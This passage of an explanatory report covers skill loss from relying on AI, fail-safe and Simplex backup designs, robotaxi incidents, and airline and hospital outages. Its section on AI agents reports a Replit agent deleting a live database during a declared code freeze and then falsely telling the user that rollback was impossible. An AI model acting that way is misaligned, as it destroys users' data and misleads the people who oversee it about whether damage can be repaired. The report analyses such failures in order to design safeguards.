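which is true when *p* is more than about 43%. A clinic that loses its AI for a few days a year would still be far ahead, although patients examined on those days would be worse off. Budzyń and colleagues question the gain itself, because the doctors in those trials may have done worse without AI after getting used to it. If so, the 8 points already include some of the loss.

### Learning with a machine from the start

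The Polish doctors had decades of experience before they used AI. Beginners who start with AI may never develop the skill they need when it fails. Researchers can test this with randomized experiments because they don't have to wait years for a skill to fade.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did better on the practice problems than students who had no chatbot, but worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of complete answers largely avoided the harm. The exam tested material the students had just been learning, so the experiment does not show what happens to an established skill.

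*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar experiment with software developers. The researchers, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, recruited 52 mostly junior engineers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Half could use an AI assistant for two programming tasks, and the other half worked without one. Everyone then took a quiz on concepts, code reading and debugging.

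The AI group scored 17% lower, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (*p* = 0.01). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group would have outscored only about 23% of the group without AI. With 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be between 0.2 and 1.3 standard deviations. The AI group's median time was about 19.5 minutes, compared with about 23 for the other group, but this difference could be due to chance.

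The largest gap was in debugging, the skill a developer most needs when an AI system writes faulty code. This is probably because people without AI ran into more errors involving the new library and had to fix them, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Bainbridge made the same point about plant operators learning a process.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to use it in these ways, so the more capable or curious participants may have been the ones who chose to ask questions. Participants took the quiz minutes after the tasks, so the experiment did not measure how much they remembered a month later or how quickly the AI group would have caught up by working alone. It also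 did not test whether experienced developers lose skills they already have.

Learning with AI does not always have this effect. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the later work of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better on measures of quality. Six people are too few to settle the question, but the two tools also leave different amounts of work to the learner. A polyp detector marks a possible polyp while the trainee still steers the camera and judges what is there, whereas a coding assistant can do the whole exercise. The guidance line and the autopilot in the robotic-arm experiment differed in the same way.

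### Which safeguards have evidence

The most common advice is to do some of the work by hand on a schedule. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions allow. Casner and colleagues also recommend more hand-flying, but with the flight director off, because following its crossbars probably does not keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp. Their results suggest that steering is a smaller problem than navigation and fault-finding, so an airline that counts only the minutes its pilots spend with the autopilot off could meet its target while those other skills continue to fade. No study described here compared airlines or crews with and without scheduled manual flying to see which handled real failures better.

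Some evidence suggests that simulator refreshers work, though not for this exact use. Casner and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Boet et al., which found that doctors retained a complex procedure for at least a year after one session in a realistic simulator. Casner and colleagues also cite a 1999 study of training on personal computers as a sign that inexpensive simulators might keep up navigation skills, but that study measured how well training transferred to an aircraft, not how long skills lasted. Simulator practice is especially useful for tasks that people may never do for real. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, describes such tasks in both the military and automated systems.

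What pilots practise in the simulator matters too. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training, and they did no better than the others on any of the three instrument faults. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covers a few familiar failures and does not prepare pilots for others. The comparison is too small to rule out a benefit, but it fits Landman's results with varied training.

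Two of the colonoscopy studies involved rotation, moving people between automated and manual work, though neither was designed to test it. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, and their detection without AI still fell. The Japanese centre had AI in only half of its units, and detection without AI did not fall over three years. Neither study included doctors who used AI all the time, so neither can show whether rotation protected anyone. If detection fell in Poland because doctors were paying less attention, more manual days might not help, since they already had plenty of practice.

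Another option is to keep people mentally involved while the machine works, for example by having pilots predict the computer's next step. This would give them practice without switching off the automation. Casner and colleagues recommend studying it but question how much people can improve at following a system that seldom fails.

For beginners, the best-supported safeguard is to limit the help the machine gives them. Bastani and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning students to a chatbot that gave hints. A software company could similarly have new developers write and debug some code themselves before delegating it, though nobody has shown that this makes them better at catching an AI system's errors later.

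Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work under each arrangement in a random order. A hospital that already uses AI could run a simpler version by switching it off on randomly chosen days and recording what its doctors find. Those days would give doctors manual practice and an early sign of lost skill, but they would probably find fewer adenomas. In the Polish figures, doctors found an adenoma in about 3 fewer patients per 100 without AI.

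## Safe states and backup controllers

Some failures develop too fast for even a well-practised person to respond, and some happen where nobody is present. In both cases the machine has to respond by itself, as Bainbridge recommended for the fastest failures. Engineers use four overlapping terms for what a machine does after a fault.

| Term | What the machine does after a fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
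| Fail-safe | It enters a safe state, a condition in which the risk is acceptably low | Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so a burst pipe puts them on |
| Fail-operational | It keeps doing its job, at least long enough to reach a safe state | An automatic landing system completes the landing after one of its computers fails |
| Graceful degradation | It loses functions in planned steps instead of all at once | An Airbus airliner's flight controls change to simpler modes |
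| Minimal risk condition | It comes to a stable stop to reduce the risk of a crash | A robotaxi, which has no driver, pulls over and parks |

A fail-safe design needs a safe state that the machine can reach from wherever it is. A train can stop almost anywhere, but an airliner over an ocean has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, so its designers rely on fail-operational systems and graceful degradation.

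The term "minimal risk condition" comes from SAE's definitions for driving automation. Despite its name, it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and some other action might carry less risk, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The automatic manoeuvre in UN Regulation 157 for drivers who ignore a takeover request also reduces risk without removing it.

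### Planned steps down in an Airbus

In the A320 and later Airbus airliners, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. A control law is the rule the computers use to convert the stick's movement into movement of those surfaces. The A320 has three main laws and a mechanical backup.

| Mode | What the pilot's controls do | What the computers still prevent |
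|---|---|---|
| Normal law | The stick sets how tightly the aircraft curves up or down and how fast it rolls | Stalls, excessive speed, steep banks and overstressing the structure |
| Alternate law | The stick works as before in pitch, but moves the roll surfaces directly | Overstressing the structure, but not a stall |
| Direct law | The stick moves the surfaces in proportion to how far the pilot pushes it | Nothing, though warnings still sound |
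| Mechanical backup | The stick has no effect, and the pilot uses the rudder pedals and a wheel that tilts the tailplane | Nothing |

Each step down relies on fewer sensors and computers. Preventing a stall, for example, requires reliable airflow measurements, so the computers stop providing this protection when the measurements disagree. The aircraft remains controllable, but the pilots have to take over some of the computers' work, as the crew of Air France 447 did when their aircraft changed to alternate law.

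The computers also have to detect a fault before they can step down. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without any command from its pilots. According to French investigators cited in Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*, the descent lasted several seconds before the autopilot corrected it. AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft* quotes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as calling the loss of height "brief and limited", but AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* reports 10 injuries on board.

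Airbus linked the event to the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which controls the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. In an alert to airlines quoted by AirInsight, Airbus warned that one type of ELAC running L104 software was vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, the elevators could move enough to overload the aircraft's structure. *Single Event Upset*, a page from the Belgian solar-data centre SIDC, identifies the most likely trigger as a high-energy particle that flipped a bit, a single 0 or 1, inside the computer.

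AeroInside also includes an early statement that the pitch-down probably happened during an "ELAC switch change", apparently when one of the aircraft's two ELACs took over from the other. If so, the changeover itself carried a risk. A particle would normally strike one computer at a time, so a healthy spare was probably available, but the wrong command seems to have reached the elevators before anything blocked it.

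On 28 November, EASA issued an emergency directive affecting about 6,000 aircraft, with a deadline of each aircraft's first flight on 30 November (ch-aviation, *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*). Airlines could comply by replacing software version L104 with the earlier L103+. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* soon reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work. EASA (2026) has since replaced the directive with one that offers other ways to comply, and attributes the weakness to a software update. That update had exposed thousands of aircraft to the same fault, but airlines could remove the update within days because they had an older version to return to.

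### A simple controller behind a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed a general way to keep the benefits of complex software without having to trust it completely. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) questioned the common belief that building software in several different ways makes a system robust. His alternative, the Simplex architecture, pairs a capable controller with a simple one. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral work Sha supervised, writes that the system keeps the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the capable one.

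It works in the following steps:

1. A complex, high-performance controller runs the system in normal conditions. Engineers may be unable to prove that it is always safe, for example because it uses machine learning.
2. A backup controller stands ready. It does less, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.
3. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety if it took over now.
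4. When the complex controller's next action would take the system beyond the point where the backup could recover, the monitor switches control to the backup.
5. The backup stabilises the system or brings it to a safe state. The complex controller can resume once the system is well within safe limits.

The monitor only needs to be programmed with the backup's limits. This is much easier than programming it to evaluate the complex controller's decisions, because the backup is simple.

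Suppose a fast, complicated program sorts a list, and a checker tests whether the result is in order and contains the same items. If the result fails, a slower program that engineers have proved correct sorts the original list. The check can wait until the sorting is finished because the original list still exists. But a car's monitor has to switch to the backup controller before a crash, because the car can't return to its earlier state afterward.

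Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a presentation of Sha's article, summarises his finding that dividing a development budget between several versions can raise or lower reliability, depending on how the versions fit together. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose that the chance of a program completing a mission without a failure is

*R* = e^(−*C*/*E*)

where *C* is the program's complexity and *E* is the effort that engineers spend on it. The full program has a complexity of 1, a simple backup has a complexity of 0.1, and the team has 10 units of effort to spend.

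| How the team spends its effort | Chance that the system fails |
|---|---|
| All of it on one complex program | 9.5% |
| A third on each of three complex programs, which take a majority vote | 16.7% |
| Half on a complex program and half on a simple backup | 0.4% |

Three versions do worse than one here because each gets too little effort. In the last row, the complex program fails 18.1% of the time, twice as often as it would with all the effort. But the backup fails only 2.0% of the time, and the system fails only if both do. This calculation is too generous because it assumes that the two fail independently and that the monitor takes no effort to build and never makes a mistake.

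### When the monitor has to switch

The time to switch depends on how long the backup needs. Consider a car travelling at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle, with a backup that can only brake. Between the decision to switch and the moment the brakes act there is a delay τ, during which the car covers a distance *v*τ. The car then slows at a rate *a* and takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so it covers another *v*²/2*a*. The monitor must therefore switch while the obstacle is still at least this far away:

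*d* = *v*τ + *v*²/2*a*

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 33 metres to stop. An automatic switch that takes 0.1 seconds adds 2 metres, so the monitor can leave the main controller in charge until the obstacle is about 35 metres away. If the backup is a person who needs 3 seconds to start braking, the delay adds 60 metres, so the warning has to come when the obstacle is about 93 metres away.

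| Speed | Braking distance | Last switching point, 0.1-second delay | Last switching point, 3-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 8 m | 9 m | 38 m |
| 20 m/s | 33 m | 35 m | 93 m |
| 30 m/s | 75 m | 78 m | 165 m |

A designer can combine the warning with the automatic switch. The car could warn the driver at 93 metres and brake by itself at 35 metres if the driver has done nothing. In the lognormal example of takeover times, more than a third of drivers need longer than 3 seconds, so the automatic switch would often be needed. The drawback is that the warning comes 2.9 seconds before the automatic switch has to act, so the car would warn drivers about many obstacles that the main controller would have handled.

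The rule also limits how fast the car may go. If a bend or a parked van hides everything more than 25 metres ahead, a car with a 0.1-second delay can obey the rule only below about 17 metres per second, or 60 km/h. Above that speed, it has already passed the last safe switching point when the obstacle appears. The formula covers only stationary obstacles. A monitor that allows for a pedestrian stepping into the road has to switch earlier or keep the car slower.

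### How a backup lets people down

A monitor can be wrong about what the backup can do. Suppose the one in the example assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared, but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3. The monitor switches to the backup 35 metres from the obstacle, and even with the brakes working properly, the car hits it at about 14 metres per second, or 51 km/h. If the monitor always assumed a wet road, it would switch at 69 metres, and on dry roads it would interrupt the main controller about twice as far from the obstacle as necessary.

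Needless switching is also dangerous. In August 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in 1,194 vehicles because it could make them brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. According to the recall record, *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), this can increase the risk of a crash. Suppose a monitor prevents one crash and brakes needlessly 1,000 times in every million hours of driving. It does more good than harm only if fewer than one in 1,000 of those needless stops causes a crash of similar severity. The designer has to know how many crashes the monitor prevents and how often its needless stops cause them, which is easy to overlook because most needless stops only annoy people.

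A backup does not protect against a fault it shares with the main controller. The autothrottle on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 acted on a false altimeter reading, and a simpler, perfectly verified autothrottle connected to the same altimeter could have done the same. Engineers can give the backup its own sensors, power supply and type of computer, but this costs money and adds parts that can fail.

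In the reliability example, the system failed 0.4% of the time with a perfect monitor and no shared faults. If a sensor that both controllers need fails in 1% of missions, the figure rises to about 1.4%. If instead the monitor misses a tenth of the complex program's failures, it rises to about 2.1%. Making the backup more reliable would then help very little, so engineers would do better to improve the monitor.

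### The Cruise crash

For a car, the obvious backup is to brake and stop, but any movement it makes after stopping needs a safety check too. On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to Koopman's timeline, the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her before it stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved off to pull out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

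The software had two main responses to a collision: keeping the car where it was or pulling over, depending on factors such as the point of impact and how severe the collision seemed. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the software had also failed to detect where the woman was and was wrong about the car's own location, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so moving it had little benefit.

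A much simpler check ended the dragging. The woman's body held the car back, making one front wheel spin, and the software detected that the car was not moving as it should and stopped it. Koopman reports that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The check worked without detecting a person, just as a Simplex monitor does not need to identify why the main controller has gone wrong. It came seconds too late because the software had no comparable check before the car started moving.

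Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a brief wait for them would have been justified, and that a car should not move after a collision until its software has determined where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it. In a later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he adds that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging.

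Cruise updated the software so that the car would stay still in the same situation. It estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven just over five million miles in total, according to the investigation report it filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Over that distance, the chance of at least one such collision is about 39% if the rate is one per 10 million miles, and about 5% if it is one per 100 million. One crash cannot settle the rate, but it fits one per 10 million better.

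Staying put can also block traffic or cause another crash, which is why Cruise's software often pulled over. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis stuck in the street may have influenced the design too.

### The Waymo blackout

Stopping in place can cause problems when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo robotaxis stopped in junctions and traffic lanes with their hazard lights flashing.

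Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm it was safe to proceed, and the outage caused so many requests at once that staff fell behind. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

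The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes a March 2026 hearing where officials reviewed the consequences. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including one at the substation.

SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure probably counts stops, not cars. Waymo had a little over 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, GSMinfo's Ukrainian summary of an investigation by Fast Company magazine, gives nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer.

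Each car's stop may have been reasonable by itself. One stopped car at one junction is a nuisance that a remote worker can soon clear. But on 20 December the blackout that disrupted the cars also overloaded the remote workers, so the cars and their backup were vulnerable to the same failure. Stanford CIS, a law-school centre, notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, and that clearing them may require moving particular cars first. This is hard to do if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

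A fleet therefore needs its own safe state, as well as one for each car. Waymo eventually used one when it suspended the service, told cars to park out of the way and returned them to depots in waves. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the company was still operating at 4 p.m. and paused at 6 p.m. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor had texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from reaching a fire. A rule that suspended new trips when unanswered requests passed a set number would probably have acted earlier, but it would also sometimes strand passengers over a brief backlog.

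Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes some of the human checks, and the company's account does not include how often those checks had caught a mistake. The Cruise car should have waited for a person before moving, whereas many of the Waymo cars probably did not need to wait. Designers can address both problems by having cars wait only when a wrong movement could seriously hurt someone, such as after a collision. But the Cruise software misjudged that kind of situation, so the test for when to wait has to be crude, for example any contact with an unidentified object.

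Preparing for power cuts did not prevent trouble at other events. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports gridlock involving Waymo cars during the city's Fourth of July celebrations, and says the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards meant to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman had already called for regulators to make companies prove that they could handle an earthquake, which might cut power, block roads and disrupt communications at the same time.

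### Stopping and undoing an AI agent

Stopping an AI agent that runs software does not reverse what the agent has already done, and it can leave a job half finished. If an agent is moving customer records from one database to another, stopping it midway may leave some records in both places and others in neither. Databases can prevent this with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all.

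In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs an online community for software founders, was building a program with an AI agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, although he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* records that he had repeatedly said not to make changes. The agent then told him that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, was impossible. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that this was wrong and "the rollback did work".

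The agent's claim could have led Lemkin to lose the data. Replit's documentation explained that a rollback also reverses database changes, as The Stack points out, but he seems to have believed the agent at first. A system that has just failed is a poor source of information about whether the damage can be repaired. People need a separate list of saved copies and a way to restore them that does not go through the agent.

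The Simplex rule has a counterpart for agents. Before each step, a monitor can check whether people could still restore the system afterwards. If so, the agent may continue; otherwise, it has to wait for approval. The table applies this rule to some common actions.

| Action by an agent | What people can do afterwards | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a file in a project that keeps old versions | Restore the old version | Automatic saving before each change |
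| Deletes records from a live database | Restore the latest backup, losing anything newer | A fresh backup, then approval |
| Sends a payment or an email | Ask for the money back or send a correction | Approval before sending |
| Publishes a password | Change the password, but not stop people who have already used it | No access to the password |

Checkpoints, the saved copies that make a rollback possible, take time to create, so people have to decide how often to make them. If each one costs *c* hours, and harmful errors occur *f* times per hour, then saving every *T* hours costs *c*/*T* per hour. An error destroys *T*/2 hours of work on average, which costs another *fT*/2 per hour. The total is lowest when

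*T* = √(2*c*/*f*)

If a checkpoint takes one minute and the agent does damage once every 200 hours, the best interval between checkpoints is about 2.6 hours. If it does damage once every 10 hours, the best interval falls to about 35 minutes.

The formula assumes that someone notices the damage at once. After a silent failure, every later checkpoint contains the damage, so people have to keep old copies for longer than an error might go undetected. A company that overwrites its backups every week cannot recover from a mistake it finds after a month. An agent with permission to delete the backups can also make recovery impossible, which is another reason to deny it access to them.

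Approval requirements need technical enforcement. Lemkin's code freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. According to Fortune (2025), Replit responded by beginning to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improving its rollback systems and developing a planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss changes without touching the live program. The first change would have prevented this deletion if the agent had access only to the development copy. Requiring approval for every small step would be a much weaker safeguard, because people who approve hundreds of harmless steps may stop reading them.

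The evidence that these safeguards work comes mostly from individual cases. The Replit rollback recovered Lemkin's data, and the A320's return to earlier software shows that a rollback can work across thousands of aircraft. Neither case shows how often recovery fails. In an essay on cleaning up after AI agents, Vanlightly also describes an agent that deleted a user's files a few days after the Replit incident. A rollback helps only if a saved copy covers whatever the agent changed, which is easier to guarantee on a hosted service than when an agent works directly on a user's computer.

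A company can test its backups before an accident by deleting a copy of its database, restoring it from the backups, and recording how long that took and what was missing. The test shows whether the backups work, but not whether the company would notice an agent's errors in time to use them.

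## Running a service by hand during an outage

An airline or a hospital has to keep serving people while its systems are down, so its staff usually turn to manual fallback, which means doing the work by hand or with simpler tools. They may do every job correctly and still fall behind, because the service normally takes on as much work as its automated systems can handle.

### How a queue outlasts the outage

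Suppose a service receives 200 jobs an hour, and its staff can do 120 an hour by hand. The queue grows by 80 jobs an hour, so after a six-hour outage 480 jobs are waiting. If the restored system can do 240 an hour, new arrivals take up 200 of those, leaving 40 for the queue, which takes another 12 hours to clear.

In general, the time to clear the queue is

*T*(*d* − *m*) / (*c* − *d*)

where *T* is the length of the outage, *d* is the number of jobs that arrive per hour, *m* is the number that staff can do by hand, and *c* is the number that the restored system can do.

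The disruption in the example lasts 18 hours. If staff take jobs in the order they arrive, 3,600 jobs are late, and two thirds of those arrive after engineers have repaired the system. The delays are fairly short, at most 2.4 hours. The next table shows the effect of changing one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Jobs waiting when the system returns | Hours to clear them |
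|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 12 |
| Staff can do 160 jobs an hour by hand | 240 | 6 |
| Engineers repair the system in 3 hours | 240 | 6 |
| The restored system can do 280 an hour | 480 | 6 |
| The restored system can do only 210 an hour | 480 | 48 |
| The service accepts only 150 jobs an hour during the outage | 180 | 4.5 |

Cutting spare capacity from 40 jobs an hour to 10 makes recovery take four times as long, even though that capacity looks wasteful on a normal day.

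The formula leaves out work that the fallback creates. Staff who have used paper often have to enter their records into the system once it returns. If entering the record of each of the 720 jobs done by hand in the example takes up half as much capacity as a new job, recovery takes 21 hours instead of 12.

### Delta's weight-and-balance outage

On Sunday 22 November 2026, just before Thanksgiving, Delta Air Lines lost the use of the system that calculates how the weight of passengers, baggage and cargo is distributed in each aircraft. An airliner cannot safely leave without this calculation, because too much weight, or weight in the wrong place, can damage the structure or make the aircraft hard to control. Staff did the calculations by hand while technicians repaired the system. Delta said the manual procedures were safe, but they slowed departures, according to IBTimes UK's *Delta System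 Glitch Throws Thanksgiving Travel Into Chaos*.

Early that morning, about 700 Delta flights were late, roughly 20% of the day's total (IBTimes UK's *Delta Air Lines System Outage Disrupts Thanksgiving Travel Across the US*). By midday the share was 48% (Gulf News' *Issue with automation system causes Delta flight delays in Atlanta*). The system was working again by the afternoon, but the share reached 58%, about 2,000 flights, by the evening.

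The morning and evening figures both work out to about 3,500 flights in total, so they seem to be shares of the whole day's schedule. A flight that had already left late would stay in the count, so the rise does not prove that the queue kept growing after the repair. But many of the flights that became late after midday were probably waiting behind earlier ones, as in the example.

Delta cancelled only 3% of its flights, about 100. It attributed about 70% of the delays and cancellations to the fault and the rest to bad weather, according to WPXI's *Automation system problem at Delta causes flight delays*. That 70% would be nearly 1,500 flights. The two causes in Delta's estimate are hard to separate, since an aircraft delayed by a manual calculation may then run into a storm. Nobody outside Delta can apply the formula properly without knowing how many flights an hour the staff could prepare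 by hand.

Delta also asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a ground stop, which held its Atlanta-bound flights at their departure airports. Aircraft waiting for a load calculation were presumably occupying gates, so new arrivals would have had nowhere to park. After about an hour, the FAA replaced the ground stop with a ground delay programme, which assigns departure times that spread out arrivals. AviationPros reports that both restrictions ended before noon.

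### The air traffic network failure of 13 November

Nine days earlier, the FAA had stopped departures nationwide because its own network was failing. The network carries radio and radar signals between remote sites and air traffic controllers. L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, was replacing copper lines with fibre and installing routers that connect old equipment to new.

The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee on 1 December that a technician had failed to install a router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October (FedScoop, *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*). The technician returned on 13 November and had trouble again because of a fault in the main fibre line that he did not know about. He "ultimately forced it through", and the router set off a flood of messages that travelled over a backup copper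 line and spread through the network.

Older equipment was soon receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic and at several that handle aircraft near airports. The problem at times affected both the controllers' primary lines and their backups (Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026)), so controllers could not rely on switching between them.

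Nobody seems to have seen the whole fault as it developed. The technician did not know about the damaged line. Controllers could tell that their signals were coming and going, but they did not trace this to a router in Arkansas. The people monitoring the network might have made the connection, but Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy later told senators that the monitoring had been inadequate. Engineers suspected two sites, the one in Arkansas and a radar facility in Amarillo, Texas. L3Harris blocked traffic from both, and technicians switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution.

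About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. Unlike Delta's passengers in a terminal, they could not wait for the network to recover, because they would run out of fuel. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout, and controllers and pilots used them to land the aircraft safely. Only critical military, police and emergency flights could take off, so the number of aircraft depending on the weakened system fell steadily. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m.

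### What Congress heard

The witnesses and the contractor gave different causes. Bedford said the cause was a bad installation on a faulty line, and that the incident had revealed "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design (Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*). L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent move from copper to fibre. Duffy told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that the router was sound but L3Harris had configured it and placed it in the network in a way that made messages loop.

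These accounts partly describe different steps in one chain of events. A damaged line can make an installation difficult, a wrong setting can start a loop, and a weak design can let the loop spread to 17 centres. But Duffy and L3Harris disagree about whether the equipment had a flaw, and each has a stake in the answer. According to Travel Noire (2026), L3Harris said it had asked the router's manufacturer to modify the software, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise said it had received no such request.

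Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate how L3Harris managed the network and to audit the FAA's oversight of the company. He acknowledged that the oversight should have been better. He also said L3Harris had not handed over the network's logs, but the company said FAA officials had been able to read them since 14 November (MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*). Bedford's root cause analysis is still preliminary, so the order of events is more certain than who was at fault.

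AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell asked why this installation had caused a national failure when 68 earlier ones had not. Those 68 successes don't rule out a serious risk. If one installation in 100 failed this badly, 68 in a row would still succeed about half the time. The FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers, so the same rate would mean about 36 such failures.

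The FAA has halted further installations during the investigation. After a similar router failure in November 2009, which did not stop flights nationwide, the agency adopted procedures for making changes safely. Bedford told the House subcommittee that he did not think those procedures had been effective (WOKV's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*).

### Why the cancellation counts differ

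News reports gave four different totals for cancelled flights.

| Period | Cancelled | Delayed | Where the count comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November, up to 8 p.m. Eastern | 5,000 | More than 10,000 | FlightAware, a flight-tracking website |
| The disruption, in a later count | 9,132 | About 7,030 | FlightAware, cited by ABC News |
| 13 November, whole day | About 12,462 | Not given | FAA |
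| Three days | More than 18,000 | Not given | Reuters |

The first count, from Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026), was taken 15 minutes before departures resumed. By the second count, cancellations had risen by about 4,100 and delays had fallen by about 3,000, which suggests that airlines later cancelled several thousand flights they had first listed as delayed. The total number of disrupted flights therefore rose by only about 1,100.

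The gap between 9,132 and 12,462 is harder to explain. The FlightAware figure may also have been an early one, or the FAA may have counted flights that the website did not. The three-day total includes cancellations on the following two days, when airlines were moving aircraft and crews back into position.

None of the four figures measures the effect of the ground stop. The FAA said the stop did not cause all of the 12,462 cancellations in its count, and airlines had already had nearly 7,000 delays the day before. The FAA's figure is best read as an upper limit on the cancellations the stop caused that day.

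The weekend of recovery also shows a limit of the simple queue. Jobs in the example can start as soon as there is capacity, but a flight needs a particular aircraft and a rested crew, and both may be stuck in another city. A ground stop of under five hours can therefore disrupt a schedule for days. Airlines can shorten the queue by cancelling flights, and they cancelled far more on 13 November than Delta did on the 22nd.

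### Halting new demand

Both ground stops limited new work to what people could still handle. Just as many passengers wanted to travel, but they waited on the ground, where it was safer. Waymo eventually cut off new work too, by suspending its robotaxi service during the San Francisco blackout.

Managers can use the formula to work out when to start turning jobs away. Suppose the managers in the example want to clear the queue within four hours of the repair. The restored system can work through 40 waiting jobs an hour, so they can let no more than 160 build up. The queue reaches that size two hours into the outage. From then on they should accept only the 120 jobs an hour that staff can do and turn away 320 over the remaining four hours of the outage.

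Staff have to decide when to start refusing jobs without knowing how long the outage will last. If engineers fix the system after two and a half hours, the service will have refused 40 jobs that it could have cleared within another hour. It is easier to set this limit before an outage, when nobody is hoping that the repair is a few minutes away.

A service can turn work away only if the work can safely wait or go elsewhere. A hospital can postpone routine operations and send some ambulances to other hospitals, but a patient already bleeding in its emergency department needs tests immediately.

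### Hospitals on paper

When a hospital loses its electronic records, staff write orders on paper, phone or carry results between departments, and type everything in afterwards. Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues compared laboratory work during downtime and normal operation at two hospitals in the mid-Atlantic United States, and interviewed 17 employees (*Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime*, 2019).

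Test results took 62% longer on average when the system was down. The estimate is rough because the paper records were incomplete, and busy staff may have been least likely to write down times when delays were worst. It also does not give the *m* in the queue formula, because it measures how long a result takes rather than how many tests the laboratory can do in an hour.

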